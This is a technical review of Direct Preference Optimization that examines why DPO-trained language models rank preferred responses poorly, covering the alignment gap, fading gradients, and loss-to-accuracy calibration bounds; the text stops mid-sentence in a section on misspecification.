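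The test also covers more comparisons than Zephyr's training did. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) uses the same recipe and names the dataset as UltraFeedback Binarized, which has one preferred and one dispreferred response per prompt. Four responses form six pairs, so a model trained on one pair per prompt gets no direct information about the other five.

A model that always ranked its training pair correctly and placed the other two responses at random would match the full order one time in twelve, or 8.3%, because fixing the order of two responses leaves 12 of the 24 possible orders. Zephyr scores only 3.5%. This suggests that it ranks many of its own training pairs wrongly, but the result isn't conclusive, because the other responses don't fall into random positions. The model may misplace them because of their length. GPT-4 may also have given two responses the same rating, and Chen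 and colleagues don't explain how the test treats such ties. They also score Stack Exchange by exact match, so the tuned models' normalised 32–33% there isn't comparable with the pairwise results either.

### Do DPO models rank their own training pairs?

Meng and colleagues came closer to testing this directly. They followed Zephyr's recipe, starting from the pretrained model Mistral 7B, and then checked whether DPO's implicit reward favoured the preferred response in UltraFeedback *training* pairs, and whether that response had the higher average log-probability. Average log-probability misranked almost half of the pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly.

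In those pairs, DPO had shifted the odds toward the better response. But the shift was too small to rank that response first, or the difference in length counteracted it, and the final order was close to random.

Unfamiliar data can't explain a model's poor score on the examples it was trained on. Chen and colleagues found the same problem in their own DPO runs on HH-RLHF, where training had corrected fewer than a tenth of the wrongly ranked training pairs by the point of lowest validation loss. Failure to generalise therefore can't fully explain the other results, because the policy's probabilities never come to reflect some of the rankings in the training data.

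### How large is the alignment gap?

Chen and colleagues define a model's alignment gap as the distance between its ranking accuracy and the idealised figure. The table breaks down their Alpaca Farm results by model. The idealised columns give the minimum, median and maximum over the five values of $\beta$, and the gap is the distance from the median in percentage points.

| Model | Normalised: observed | Normalised: idealised | Gap | Raw: observed | Raw: idealised | Gap |
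|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr DPO | 54% | 86 / 98 / 100% | 44 | 42% | 90 / 99 / 100% | 57 |
| Tulu 2 DPO | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% | 44 | 42% | 91 / 99 / 100% | 57 |
| Gemma IT | 54% | 73 / 73 / 97% | 19 | 40% | 67 / 93 / 100% | 53 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% | 44 | 40% | 91 / 99 / 100% | 59 |

These are very large gaps, and several things make them hard to interpret.

Most importantly, the idealised policy has trained perfectly on the Alpaca Farm votes themselves. Nothing in the documentation that Chen and colleagues cite indicates that any of the four real models had trained on those votes, and Zephyr's preferences came from GPT-4, while Alpaca Farm's came from people. A gap of 44 points could therefore have three causes, which the calculation can't separate: the model may not have learned its own training pairs, what it learned may not carry over to new pairs, and its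 annotators may have disagreed with the Alpaca Farm raters.

The near-certainty that the calculation assigns to unanimous votes also widens the gap.

Idealised accuracy also depends on $\beta$. It rises as $\beta$ falls, so the median of the five values is the result for $\beta = 1$. Chen and colleagues trained their own Llama 2 model with $\beta = 0.1$. For a model trained at that setting, the correct idealised accuracy would be at least as high as the median, and the gap would be at least as wide.

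At the other end of the range, the raw figures are hard to reconcile with the published formula. With $\beta = 10$, a unanimous vote can correct an error of at most about 0.69 nats, and a three-to-one vote can correct only 0.11. The SFT version of Zephyr ranks 41.5% of the pairs correctly before any preference training. For the idealised figure to reach 90%, nearly half of all pairs would have to be wrong by less than 0.69 nats over the whole response. A single extra token can change a response's log-probability by more than that. Either the Alpaca Farm responses are extraordinarily close in probability, or the calculation differs from the formula. If the formula is right, a model trained at $\beta = 10$ should have an idealised raw accuracy only a little above its reference model's, and almost no gap.

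Two smaller inconsistencies are also reasons to be cautious about the exact numbers. First, the observed scores listed for Gemma IT (53.6% and 40.4%) match another table's scores for the pretrained Gemma 7B, while that table gives 55.6% and 39.1% for Gemma IT. Second, one version of the test includes tied votes and counts a tie as correct if the model's probabilities for the two responses are within 0.01 of each other. Whole responses have probabilities far below 0.01, so nearly every tie should count as correct and the raw scores should rise. Instead they fall, from 42% to 36% for Zephyr. The code may have compared log-probabilities, which would make the tie rule much stricter.

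The gap remains despite this at the small values of $\beta$ common in DPO. At $\beta = 0.1$, the corrections justified by three-to-one and unanimous votes should be enough to rank most pairs correctly, yet the observed scores are near 50% or below. But the data support the claim that scores are far below the ideal much better than they support any specific estimate of the gap.

### A measurement from 2025

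Deng and colleagues ran a more recent test in 2025, when they measured ordinary DPO for comparison with a new variant they were introducing. They used Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each in two setups. The "base" setup follows Zephyr's recipe, while the "instruct" setup starts from the developer's finished chat model and uses preference pairs generated by that model. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the results may not hold for newer or larger ones.

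One of their tests uses *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark designed to separate the substance of a response from its style. The preferred response has the better style in the easy pairs, a matching style in the normal pairs, and the worse style in the hard pairs. The figures are DPO's ranking accuracy.

| Setup | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 89.8% | 58.7% | 18.7% | 55.8% |
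| Llama 3 8B, base | 91.6% | 57.4% | 15.0% | 54.6% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 91.3% | 55.5% | 12.9% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 89.6% | 55.4% | 15.1% | 53.4% |

The averages look like those that Chen and colleagues reported, but the breakdown shows that the models aren't guessing. A policy that always favoured the better-styled response, and tossed a coin when the styles matched, would score 100%, 50% and 0%. The DPO models come fairly close to that. On the normal pairs, where style is no help, they beat chance by between 5 and 9 points. (For comparison, *RM-Bench* reports an average of 69.5% for a separate reward model with 340 billion parameters.)

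Deng and colleagues also tested DPO on UltraFeedback, where it scored much higher. On pairs from the same distribution as the training data, scores range from 64.7% for the Llama 3 base setup to 82.2% for the Mistral instruct setup. Taken at face value, these scores contradict the claim that tuned models stay below 60%. They are also hard to reconcile with the result from Meng and colleagues, who used the same base model and the same two datasets as the Mistral base setup. DPO scores 69.7% in that setup, whereas Meng and colleagues found an order close to random.

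The two groups may not have measured the same thing. Deng and colleagues define ranking accuracy by the policy's own probabilities, but they also describe it as the accuracy of "an implicit reward model". If the UltraFeedback scores are reward accuracies, there is no conflict, since Meng and colleagues found that the two measures disagree on a large share of pairs. It is also unclear whether length normalisation applies. Deng and colleagues say that the raw and transformed scores order a pair the same way for most DPO-style methods, but the orderings can differ when a method divides the two log-probabilities by different lengths, as SimPO does.

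The choice of pairs may also matter. In all four setups, DPO scores higher on unfamiliar prompts (76% to 87%) than on familiar ones, which suggests that the test sets differ in difficulty. The published tables give no ranking accuracy for the models before DPO, so readers can't tell how much of the 65–82% came from preference training. This omission is serious given the SHP results. The numbers give reason to doubt that 60% is a general ceiling, but they don't show that DPO raised ranking accuracy.

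### Which accuracy should count?

Researchers disagree about whether low ranking accuracy is a failure. Chen and colleagues give two reasons for studying ranking accuracy, besides the argument that users receive text sampled from the policy. They say that many preference learning algorithms are designed to achieve high ranking accuracy, and that DPO "directly optimizes" it.

The claim about DPO is the weaker of these. Chen and colleagues support it with a proof that if the reference model ranks a pair correctly and the DPO loss on that pair is 0.6 or less, the tuned model also ranks it correctly. A loss below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ means that the reward margin is positive, so the odds have moved towards the better response, and a response that was already ahead stays ahead. The proof doesn't show that DPO is designed to correct wrong rankings, and Chen and colleagues themselves call the result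 "somewhat moot" for real reference models.

Wills and colleagues treat reward accuracy as the natural test of DPO, because the loss trains the model to predict the preferred response by the sign of the reward margin. They acknowledge that a perfect score does not guarantee that the preferred response is more probable than the rejected one or that the model writes better text.

Meng and colleagues hold a third position. They agree with Chen and colleagues that the policy's own probabilities matter, but they think the relevant quantity is the *average* log-probability, because it approximates what guides generation. Chen and colleagues doubt that it does. The disagreement depends partly on how a system generates text. If it samples each token from the policy's unadjusted probabilities, it produces a whole response with its raw probability, as Chen and colleagues assume. In beam search, the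 system keeps several candidate texts and selects among them by score, commonly the average log-probability.

*RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, provides some direct evidence about how much the choice of measure matters. It tests ten DPO models with and without their reference models. With the reference model, each pair's order depends on the implicit reward, and without it, on the policy's probabilities alone. The models did clearly worse without it. Length is unlikely to be the reason if the probabilities were not normalized for length, because such probabilities tend to favor shorter responses, and the preferred responses in *RewardBench* are about as long as the others or shorter.

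This result fits the account given by Wills and colleagues, in which DPO training stores information about preferences in the difference between two models, and much of it is lost when one of them is missing. Reward accuracy is the fairer test of whether DPO learned from its data, but ranking accuracy is still the right test for anyone who relies on the tuned model's probabilities alone.

Chen and colleagues also raise a safety concern. Language models are used to judge other models' responses and to produce their own training signals, so poor rankings could feed back into later models. The measurements above only partly address this concern, because a model acting as a judge usually reads both responses and writes a verdict rather than assigning each a probability, and it could do one task well and the other badly. The risk is most direct in systems that score a response by its likelihood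 under the tuned policy without correcting for the reference model.

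## Why does the loss fall while wrong rankings stay wrong?

The DPO loss measures only how far the odds have moved towards the better response since training began, so the same move lowers the loss by the same amount on every pair. Whether that move also puts the pair in the right order depends on how far behind the better response started. Chen and colleagues worked out how low the loss must go before the order is right, then trained models of three sizes to see how often that happens.

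### The loss that a correct ranking requires

Write $\ell$ for the policy's log-ratio on a pair and $c$ for the reference log-ratio, which is positive when the reference model ranks the pair wrongly. The loss on the pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\ell + c)\big).$$

Chen and colleagues prove that the policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if

$$\mathcal{L} \leq -\log \sigma(\beta c).$$

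The proof starts from the definition of a correct ranking, $\ell \geq 0$. Adding $c$ to both sides and multiplying by $\beta$, which is positive, gives $\beta(\ell + c) \geq \beta c$. Since $-\log\sigma(t)$ decreases as $t$ increases, applying it to both sides reverses the inequality and gives the condition on the loss. Each step is reversible, so the two conditions are equivalent.

The table shows the threshold at $\beta = 0.1$.

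| Reference log-ratio (nats) | Reward margin needed | Highest loss with a correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | −5 | 5.007 |
| −10 | −1 | 1.313 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.313 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.0067 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.000045 |

Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693. If the reference model gives the better response a log-probability 10 nats higher than the worse one, the loss can almost double before the ranking becomes wrong. If it gives the worse response a log-probability 50 nats higher, the loss has to fall by 99% before the ranking becomes right.

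The average loss can therefore fall a lot without any change in ranking accuracy. If training gives a reward margin of 2 to both a pair with $c = -10$ and a pair with $c = 50$, the average loss drops from 0.693 to 0.127. Ranking accuracy stays at 50%, because a margin of 2 shifts each pair by 20 nats, which leaves the second pair's better response 30 nats behind the worse one.

Chen and colleagues say that even mild errors in the reference model can make a correct ranking "virtually impossible" for DPO to learn. The theorem alone doesn't show this, because it relates a policy's loss to its ranking and doesn't cover how easily training can reach a given loss. At $\beta = 0.1$, correcting a 10-nat error takes a reward margin of only 1, which is not extreme. The loss threshold also depends heavily on $\beta$. To correct a 50-nat error, the loss must fall to 0.0067 at $\beta = 0.1$ but only to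 0.474 at $\beta = 0.01$, although the probabilities have to move just as far.

### How the training signal fades

Part of the reason why training stops short of the threshold lies in the gradient, which sets the size and direction of each update. Let $m = \beta(\ell + c)$ be the reward margin. Since $-\log\sigma(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m})$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $m$ is

$$-\frac{e^{-m}}{1 + e^{-m}} = -\sigma(-m).$$

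The reference log-ratio is a constant, so only $\ell$ changes with the model's parameters $\theta$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_\theta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

A training step moves the parameters in the direction that raises the policy's log-ratio in the bracket. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ weights the pair in that step, and it shrinks as the reward margin grows, whether or not the policy ranks the pair correctly yet. The next table shows this for a 50-nat error at $\beta = 0.1$.

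| Policy's log-ratio (nats) | Reward margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| −40 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| −30 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| −20 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| −10 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

By the time the better response has closed 20 nats of the 50-nat gap, the loss on the pair has fallen by 82% and the weight has dropped to 0.12. When the two responses become equally likely, the weight is about 1/75 of its starting value.

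To estimate how much this slows the correction, suppose that the margin grows at a rate proportional to the weight and that nothing else affects it. The time needed to reach a margin $m$ is then proportional to $m + e^m - 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, compared with a 10-nat error, a 50-nat error takes 56 times as long to correct and a 100-nat error takes about 8,100 times as long.

At $\beta = 0.01$, the problem largely disappears for errors of this size, because the weight on the 50-nat pair is still 0.38 when the order becomes right. The gradient is also proportional to $\beta$, but this matters less in practice because optimisers such as RMSProp, which Chen and colleagues used for DPO, rescale each gradient by its recent size. The fading weight is therefore a good explanation for uncorrected errors at $\beta = 0.1$ and above, but a weak one at 0.01 unless the errors reach hundreds of nats.

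In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this fading "premature satisfaction". *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) describes the same effect in models that take images as well as text: if the reference model gives the preferred response almost no probability, the reward margin can become very large during training, and the gradient then vanishes.

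DPO's gradient gives more weight to pairs that the *implicit reward* ranks wrongly, and these may not be the pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. A pair's weight exceeds 0.5 only when its reward margin is negative, which means that training has moved the odds in the wrong direction. A pair that the policy's own probabilities rank wrongly can still have a positive margin and a tiny weight. At the first step, all pairs have the same weight, however the reference model ranks them. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites the finding that DPO rarely corrects misranked pairs, and presents it as surprising because researchers describe the gradient as emphasising the pairs that a model gets wrong.

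As a result, DPO also updates the policy on pairs that need no correction. A pair that the reference model already ranks correctly by 50 nats starts with a weight of 0.5, the same as a pair that it ranks wrongly by 50 nats. Deng and colleagues call large updates on correctly ranked pairs overfitting and small updates on wrongly ranked pairs underfitting. They argue that DPO is prone to both because it sets each pair's target from the reference model, regardless of how the policy currently ranks the pair.

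A fading gradient isn't always a defect. If 88% of raters prefer the better response, a margin of 2 already minimizes the expected loss, even if the policy still ranks the worse response higher.

### How many wrong pairs did training correct?

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, using supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, with three random seeds for each model. They sorted 1,000 randomly chosen training pairs into four groups, according to whether the reference model had ranked the pair correctly and whether the policy did so at each point in training. This separates the pairs that DPO corrected from the pairs it made wrong, which cancel out in overall accuracy.

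They discuss in detail one Pythia run that lasted five epochs, or passes through the data. At the point of lowest validation loss, where a developer would normally stop training, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Meanwhile, the loss fell and the reward margin rose in every group except the pairs that went from right to wrong. Much of the effect of training was to widen the margin on pairs that were already in the right order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the validation loss had begun to rise, when the model was overfitting. They drew the same conclusion from the other runs, but the 10% figure comes from this one.

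The result fits the theorem and the gradient argument, but it doesn't show that fading weights are the cause. Most of the GPT-2 and Pythia runs reached their lowest validation loss at the end of the first epoch, and the Llama runs lasted only one epoch. By the end of that first epoch, a model had used each pair in only one update. Nearly all the movement in a pair's log-ratio must have come from updates on other pairs, so the pair's own weight can't have mattered much. Fading could still slow training as a whole, because updates shrink as margins grow across the dataset.

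Noisy labels may also have stopped training early. If 75% of raters agree on a typical pair, the average validation loss can't go below 0.56. It reaches that minimum at a margin of 1.1, which is a shift of 11 nats at $\beta = 0.1$. A model that reached this minimum would still leave errors larger than 11 nats in place, and a larger average shift would raise the validation loss. Chen and colleagues conclude that the DPO objective is "ill-formulated to induce a high ranking accuracy". The experiment supports this conclusion for training that stops at the usual point, but it doesn't separate the effect of the objective from the effects of a short training run and unreliable annotators.

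Response length also affects the count, because the sorting uses total probabilities without length normalisation. Many of the "wrong" pairs are probably wrong only because the better response is longer. To correct them, a model would have to make a long answer more probable *in total* than a short one, which it doesn't need to do to write good long answers.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they trained on only one dataset because they lacked computing power, and say they expect the same results on other datasets based on their theory. The theorem does hold on any dataset, but the share of pairs that training corrects has to be measured, and it could differ with cleaner labels, another $\beta$ or a newer model. All three models date from 2023 or earlier, and the largest has seven billion parameters.

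### Which pairs stay wrong

Computing the reference log-ratio requires only scoring both responses with the reference model, so developers can find the pairs with the highest thresholds before training. Chen and colleagues propose the log-ratio as a measure of how hard a pair is to learn.

To test this, they plotted each training pair's reference log-ratio against its loss at the best checkpoint. The pairs that the tuned models ranked correctly were mostly the ones that the reference model had already ranked correctly. (The theorem's curve separates the correct pairs from the incorrect ones exactly, but it would do so for any policy, so this separation isn't evidence about training. The informative part is how few pairs with a positive log-ratio had crossed the curve.)

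They also print individual examples from the Pythia model, with losses averaged over three seeds.

| Group | Subject of the pair | Reference log-ratio (nats) | Loss after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to learn | Choosing a VPN service | 457.6 | 3.05 |
| Hard to learn | Bath toys | 423.4 | 2.2 |
| Hard to learn | Whether brainwashing is real | 418.7 | 0.95 |
| Easy to flip | Putting heavy things in a piano | 0.26 | 0.86 |
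| Easy to flip | Holidays in Austria | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Easy to flip | Skills of a receptionist | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Easy to learn | Twice-baked potatoes | −675.9 | 0.16 |
| Easy to learn | Putting fondant on a cake | −562.1 | 0.052 |
| Easy to learn | Margot Robbie films | −522.5 | 0.003 |

Chen and colleagues observe that the hard pairs are much longer than the easy ones, and that the easy pairs generally have clearer labels. In the VPN pair, the annotator preferred a long paragraph of advice to "You're welcome." If the paragraph has about 200 tokens, an average negative log-probability of a little over two nats per token accounts for the whole log-ratio. A large log-ratio can therefore result from the preferred response being much longer, even if the preference isn't subtle.

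All three losses on the hard pairs are above the starting value of 0.693, so in at least one seed training moved the odds *away* from the better response. Fading weights can't explain this, because the weight equals $1 - e^{-\mathcal{L}}$, so a pair with a loss of 3.05 has a weight of 0.95, close to the maximum. These pairs had a strong training signal, but the updates from other pairs outweighed it.

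Length may be the cause here too. DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, and the same decline per token reduces a long response's total log-probability more. If the decline averaged 0.15 nats per token, the 200-token paragraph would lose 30 nats and the two-word reply less than one. At $\beta = 0.1$, that gives a reward margin of about −3 and a loss of about 3, close to the published figure.

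Of the three pairs that should be easy to flip, the piano example still has a loss of 0.86, so at least one seed ranked it wrongly even though the reference model was off by only a quarter of a nat. Its label is questionable, because the annotator preferred a joke about a "dumpster fire piano" to an offer of suggestions. If $\beta$ was 0.1, all three seeds corrected the other two pairs.

The log-ratios of the easy pairs are hard to believe. The worse response to the potato question is "What is a twice-baked potato?", which is about ten tokens long. For the log-ratio to be −675.9, those tokens would need an average log-probability below −60 nats, far lower than a language model would assign to ordinary English. Either the printed response is incomplete or the number is wrong, so these examples are weak evidence about what makes a pair easy.

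The reference log-ratio sets how large a pair's margin must become, while ambiguity affects how fast the margin grows. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback into three levels by the gap between the two responses' ratings, and used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on 5,000 pairs from each level. When the gap was smaller, the loss fell more slowly, and reward accuracy and reward margins were lower. About half of the pairs in UltraFeedback have a rating gap below 1. Pang and colleagues didn't measure how the policy itself ranked the responses, but the theorem implies that a slow-growing margin will leave some pairs wrongly ranked even when the reference error is small.

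### Evidence from newer models

Of the 2025 and 2026 experiments, the one by Yuan and colleagues comes closest to repeating the work on training dynamics. They trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback for one epoch and tracked how many evaluation pairs the policy's own probabilities ranked correctly. After DPO, 55.9% of the pairs were ranked correctly, which is in the range Chen and colleagues had reported, despite the newer model and different dataset.

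They also tested a remedy that Chen and colleagues had suggested, using a better reference model. They scored UltraFeedback's training pairs with three versions of Llama 3 8B: the pretrained model, the SFT model and a model tuned with SimPO. Stronger reference models made fewer errors, but the SimPO model still ranked about 45% of the pairs wrongly.

An altered version of the DPO loss provides a rough test of the gradient explanation. It sets the reference log-ratio to zero whenever the reference model ranks a pair wrongly, and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. The weight on a wrongly ranked pair then stays above 0.5 until the policy ranks it correctly. With the same starting model and settings, ranking accuracy was 60.4%, 4.5 points higher than with DPO, so the reference model's errors do hold back some corrections. But the policy still ranked almost 40% of the pairs wrongly, even though the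 training signal no longer faded early. These were evaluation pairs, so some of the remaining errors may occur because the corrections carry over poorly to new examples.

Liu and colleagues give another reason to doubt that misranked pairs merely need more weight. They compared DPO with two other losses. The loss that gave extra weight to pairs the implicit reward ranks wrongly led to lower win rates than DPO, while the loss that gave extra weight to correctly ranked pairs led to higher ones. Extra weight on misranked pairs seems to have made the model's responses worse, perhaps because many of those pairs have bad labels. The comparison is based on win rates, so it doesn't show how many pairs each loss corrected.

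*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) compared seven reference models and concluded that the choice "is not of significant consequence", because most of the training signal comes from the preference data. This conflicts with the theorem less than it seems to. The reward margin starts at zero with any reference model, so a measure based on the margin could give similar results for all of them. The policy's ranking also depends on the reference log-ratio, so two policies with identical margins can rank responses differently.

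The UltraFeedback scores from Deng and colleagues are still the strongest apparent counterexample. They reported 64.7% accuracy for Llama 3 8B in the base setup, while Yuan and colleagues measured 55.9% with the same pretrained model and the same two training datasets. The two teams may have used different evaluation pairs or defined accuracy differently. Neither team separated the pairs by whether the model ranked them correctly before and after training, so their figures don't show how many wrong rankings DPO corrected.

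## Does a low loss guarantee the right order relative to the reference model?

Reward accuracy is easier to achieve than ranking accuracy because the reference model's errors don't count against it. On recorded labels, a pair with a zero or negative margin has a loss of at least log 2, about 0.693. If the average loss over a dataset is $L$, the implicit reward therefore fails to match at most a fraction $L/0.693$ of the labels. An average loss of 0.1 limits the failures to 14%. But with 75% agreement among raters, the lowest possible average loss on new votes is 0.56, which limits the failures only to 81%. A useful guarantee has to subtract the part of the loss that comes from disagreement among raters.

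### A guarantee based on excess loss

Wills and colleagues do this by measuring the excess loss, $\mathcal{L}(f) - \mathcal{L}^*$. Here $\mathcal{L}(f)$ is the average loss of a predictor $f$, and $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest average loss that any function of the prompt and the two responses could reach. They score reward accuracy $P(f)$ against the vote of one random rater. The best possible accuracy $P^*$ is then the average size of the majority, which is 75% if three raters in four agree on every pair. Their bound is

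$$P^* - P(f) \leq \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\mathcal{L}(f) - \mathcal{L}^*}.$$

A loss is *consistent* if minimising it also maximises accuracy. A *calibration* inequality like this one also bounds how much accuracy a model can lose when it comes close to the minimum without reaching it. Wills and colleagues present both results as standard facts about the logistic loss, and claim only that applying them to DPO is new.

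The proof starts with one pair. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers $y_w$, and the model's margin $m$ implies a share $q = \sigma(m)$. The loss is lowest at $q = \alpha$, and the excess above that minimum is the KL divergence between coins that land heads with probabilities $\alpha$ and $q$. Pinsker's inequality then gives $|\alpha - q| \leq \sqrt{\text{excess}/2}$.

The model loses no accuracy on the pair if $q$ is on the same side of one half as $\alpha$. If $q$ is on the opposite side, accuracy falls by $|2\alpha - 1|$, which is at most $2|\alpha - q|$ because one half lies between $\alpha$ and $q$. If $q$ is exactly one half, the drop is half as large. So the drop in accuracy on one pair is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the model's excess loss on that pair. The same bound holds for averages over many pairs, because the average of the square roots is never more than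 the square root of the average.

| Excess loss | Largest possible shortfall in reward accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20 points |
| 0.005 | 10 points |
| 0.00125 | 5 points |
| 0.00005 | 1 point |

The bound can be almost exact. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the better response in every pair, and a model gives every pair a margin just below zero. Its loss is about 0.693 and the lowest possible loss is 0.673, so the excess is 0.02. The model matches 40% of votes, 20 points below the 60% it could have matched. When raters are closely divided, a model can come near the best possible loss while getting every pair wrong.

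Developers rarely know the excess loss, because one verdict per pair doesn't show how much raters disagree. At a validation loss of 0.58, the excess is 0.018 and the shortfall is at most 19 points if 75% of raters agree on each pair. If 80% agree, the excess is 0.08 and the limit rises to 40 points.

Wills and colleagues also bound the excess loss in advance, for a model that fits its training data as well as it can. Their bound is a sum of terms for the limits of the model, preferences that no score can represent, and the size of the dataset. With 60,000 pairs and scores between −5 and 5, one of the dataset-size terms is 0.11 at 95% confidence. That term alone allows a shortfall of 47 points, and reducing the shortfall it allows to 5 points would take about 470 million pairs. Worst-case bounds like this are often very loose, and this one covers a simpler type of network than a language model,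 so it does not predict real accuracy.

The guarantee is even weaker for the quality of the policy than for the order of its rankings. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) combines a similar square-root bound on ranking error with a theorem that uses ranking error to bound the policy's error. The resulting bound on the policy's error shrinks only with the fourth root of the excess loss. Up to constants, an excess loss of 0.0001 gives a bound of 0.1.

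### Two responses with almost the same score

$\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest loss among all functions, and a given network may be unable to reach it. It would be more practical to compare a model's loss with the lowest loss the same network could reach with any weights. Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove in *Mind the Gap* that coming close to the network's lowest loss can guarantee nothing about the order.

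They consider a class of scoring functions, such as all the implicit rewards that one network can produce, and make three assumptions:

- For any pair, the class contains a function that ranks it correctly, whichever response is better.
- For any number $\varepsilon > 0$, however small, there are two different responses to some prompt whose scores differ by less than $\varepsilon$ under *every* function in the class. Mohri and Zhong call this equicontinuity, although their condition is weaker than the usual one.
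- The class contains the function that scores every response as zero. In DPO this is simply the untrained policy.

Suppose a guarantee bounds the shortfall in accuracy by $\Gamma(\text{excess loss})$, with both quantities measured against the best function in the class. If the bound holds for every function and every possible dataset, and $\Gamma$ is non-decreasing and continuous at zero, then $\Gamma$ is at least 1 everywhere. Such a bound is uninformative because the shortfall can never exceed 1, or 100 percentage points.

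For example, suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France, and the data contain only one pair of responses, the nearly synonymous "The capital is Paris" and "The capital city is Paris". Suppose also that every rater prefers the second, and that no function in the class can separate the two scores by more than 0.01.

| Function | Reward margin | Loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the class | 0.01 | 0.688 | 0% |
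| Zero function | 0 | 0.693 | 100% |
| Wrong by the same amount | −0.01 | 0.698 | 100% |

The zero function's loss is only 0.005 above the best in the class, but its error is 100 points higher. By equicontinuity, there is another pair whose scores never differ by more than 0.0001, and there are further pairs with ever smaller limits. Along this series, the excess loss approaches zero while the excess error stays at 100 points, so no useful $\Gamma$ can exist. The argument holds for any continuous loss that never rises as the margin grows, including the hinge and exponential losses as well as DPO's logistic loss.

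The zero function has an error of 100% only because Mohri and Zhong resolve ties in favour of the response listed first, which in their proof is the worse one. If ties got half credit, its error would be 50%. The theorem doesn't depend on this convention, because the function in the last row ranks the pair wrongly however ties are resolved, and its loss is still within 0.01 of the best.

### How both theorems can be true

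The theorems measure excess loss from different baselines. The raters in the example are unanimous, so an unrestricted predictor could make the margin arbitrarily large, and $\mathcal{L}^*$ is zero. The zero function therefore has an excess loss of 0.693 relative to $\mathcal{L}^*$. At that excess loss, the bound from Wills and colleagues permits a shortfall of 118 points, more than the maximum possible, so the example doesn't violate it. Mohri and Zhong instead measure from 0.688, the lowest loss possible within this class.

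The loss in the example is never low in absolute terms. Mohri and Zhong write in their abstract that minimising the loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. Their theorem doesn't show that, and it can't happen with the DPO loss, because every misranked pair contributes at least 0.693 to the total. But a loss that has stopped falling doesn't show that the orders are right, because it may have reached the limit of what the model can represent.

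Mohri and Zhong also prove that the guarantee is restored if every function in the class separates every pair by a reward margin of at least $M$, in either direction. The shortfall is then at most the excess loss divided by $M$. With $M = 1$, an excess of 0.02 allows a shortfall of 2 points instead of 20. They acknowledge that continuous models can hardly meet this condition. Suppose a continuous model prefers response A for one prompt and response B for another. If one could change the first prompt gradually into the second, the difference in scores would have to pass through zero on the way.

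They therefore change the loss so that training targets a margin, and they develop this idea into a method called SA-DPO. The worst case remains, because the altered loss is still continuous and non-increasing and the negative theorem therefore applies to it too. Their positive guarantee for this loss has an extra term for margins that the class can't reach. For the Paris pair and a target margin of 1, that term is above 0.99, so the guarantee again permits an error of nearly 100%.

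### How much do near-synonyms matter?

The theorem concerns a guarantee that holds on every possible dataset, including one with a single awkward pair. Real datasets contain a mix of pairs. If 5% of comparisons involve nearly identical responses, getting all of them wrong lowers reward accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. These mistakes would often be harmless, because it rarely matters which of two interchangeable answers a model favours. They would matter where a small change in wording reverses the meaning, such as when two answers differ by one digit or by the word "not".

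Language models probably don't satisfy the assumptions either. Mohri and Zhong argue that these models do because they are continuous functions, but text is discrete. With a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length, there are finitely many pairs. By the first assumption, for each pair, some function in the class separates it by an amount above zero. Because there are finitely many pairs, the smallest of these amounts is also above zero. Equicontinuity requires some pair to fall below that smallest amount under every function in the class, but no pair can, so the two assumptions contradict each other here.

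Mohri and Zhong accept part of this. They prove that the guarantee holds again when the data contain finitely many pairs with fixed, non-contradictory labels, provided that the model can rank them all and can scale up its logits (the raw numbers it converts into probabilities) without limit. The problem remains in practice, because a short training run, or one that adjusts few weights, may not let a model use its full range of logits.

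Their own experiment suggests that models can separate near-synonyms fairly well. They trained on 100 synthetic pairs with the same meaning and almost the same wording. Over five runs, standard DPO stopped at an average loss of 0.17, which they describe as stalling. But the average reward margin was about 1.7, well above zero, and at that loss at most 24% of the pairs can have the wrong order.

They also trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback and divided the test pairs by how similar the two responses were in meaning. DPO's accuracy was 76.6% on the more distinct half, 71.6% on the more similar half, and 59.0% on the most ambiguous fifth. (They define accuracy by the sign of a score difference, so for DPO these are probably reward accuracies.) With Qwen2.5 7B and another dataset, accuracy on the two halves was 77.4% and 72.7%. Lower accuracy on similar responses is consistent with the theorem,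 but less reliable labels would also lower it, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

### DPO as a weighted projection

A model may be able to fit any one pair and still be unable to fit several at once. On each pair, the excess loss is the KL divergence between the raters' true preference probability and the one that the model implies. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* adds these up over a dataset in which raters compared responses $i$ and $j$ a total of $n_{ij}$ times. DPO then chooses the implicit reward that minimises

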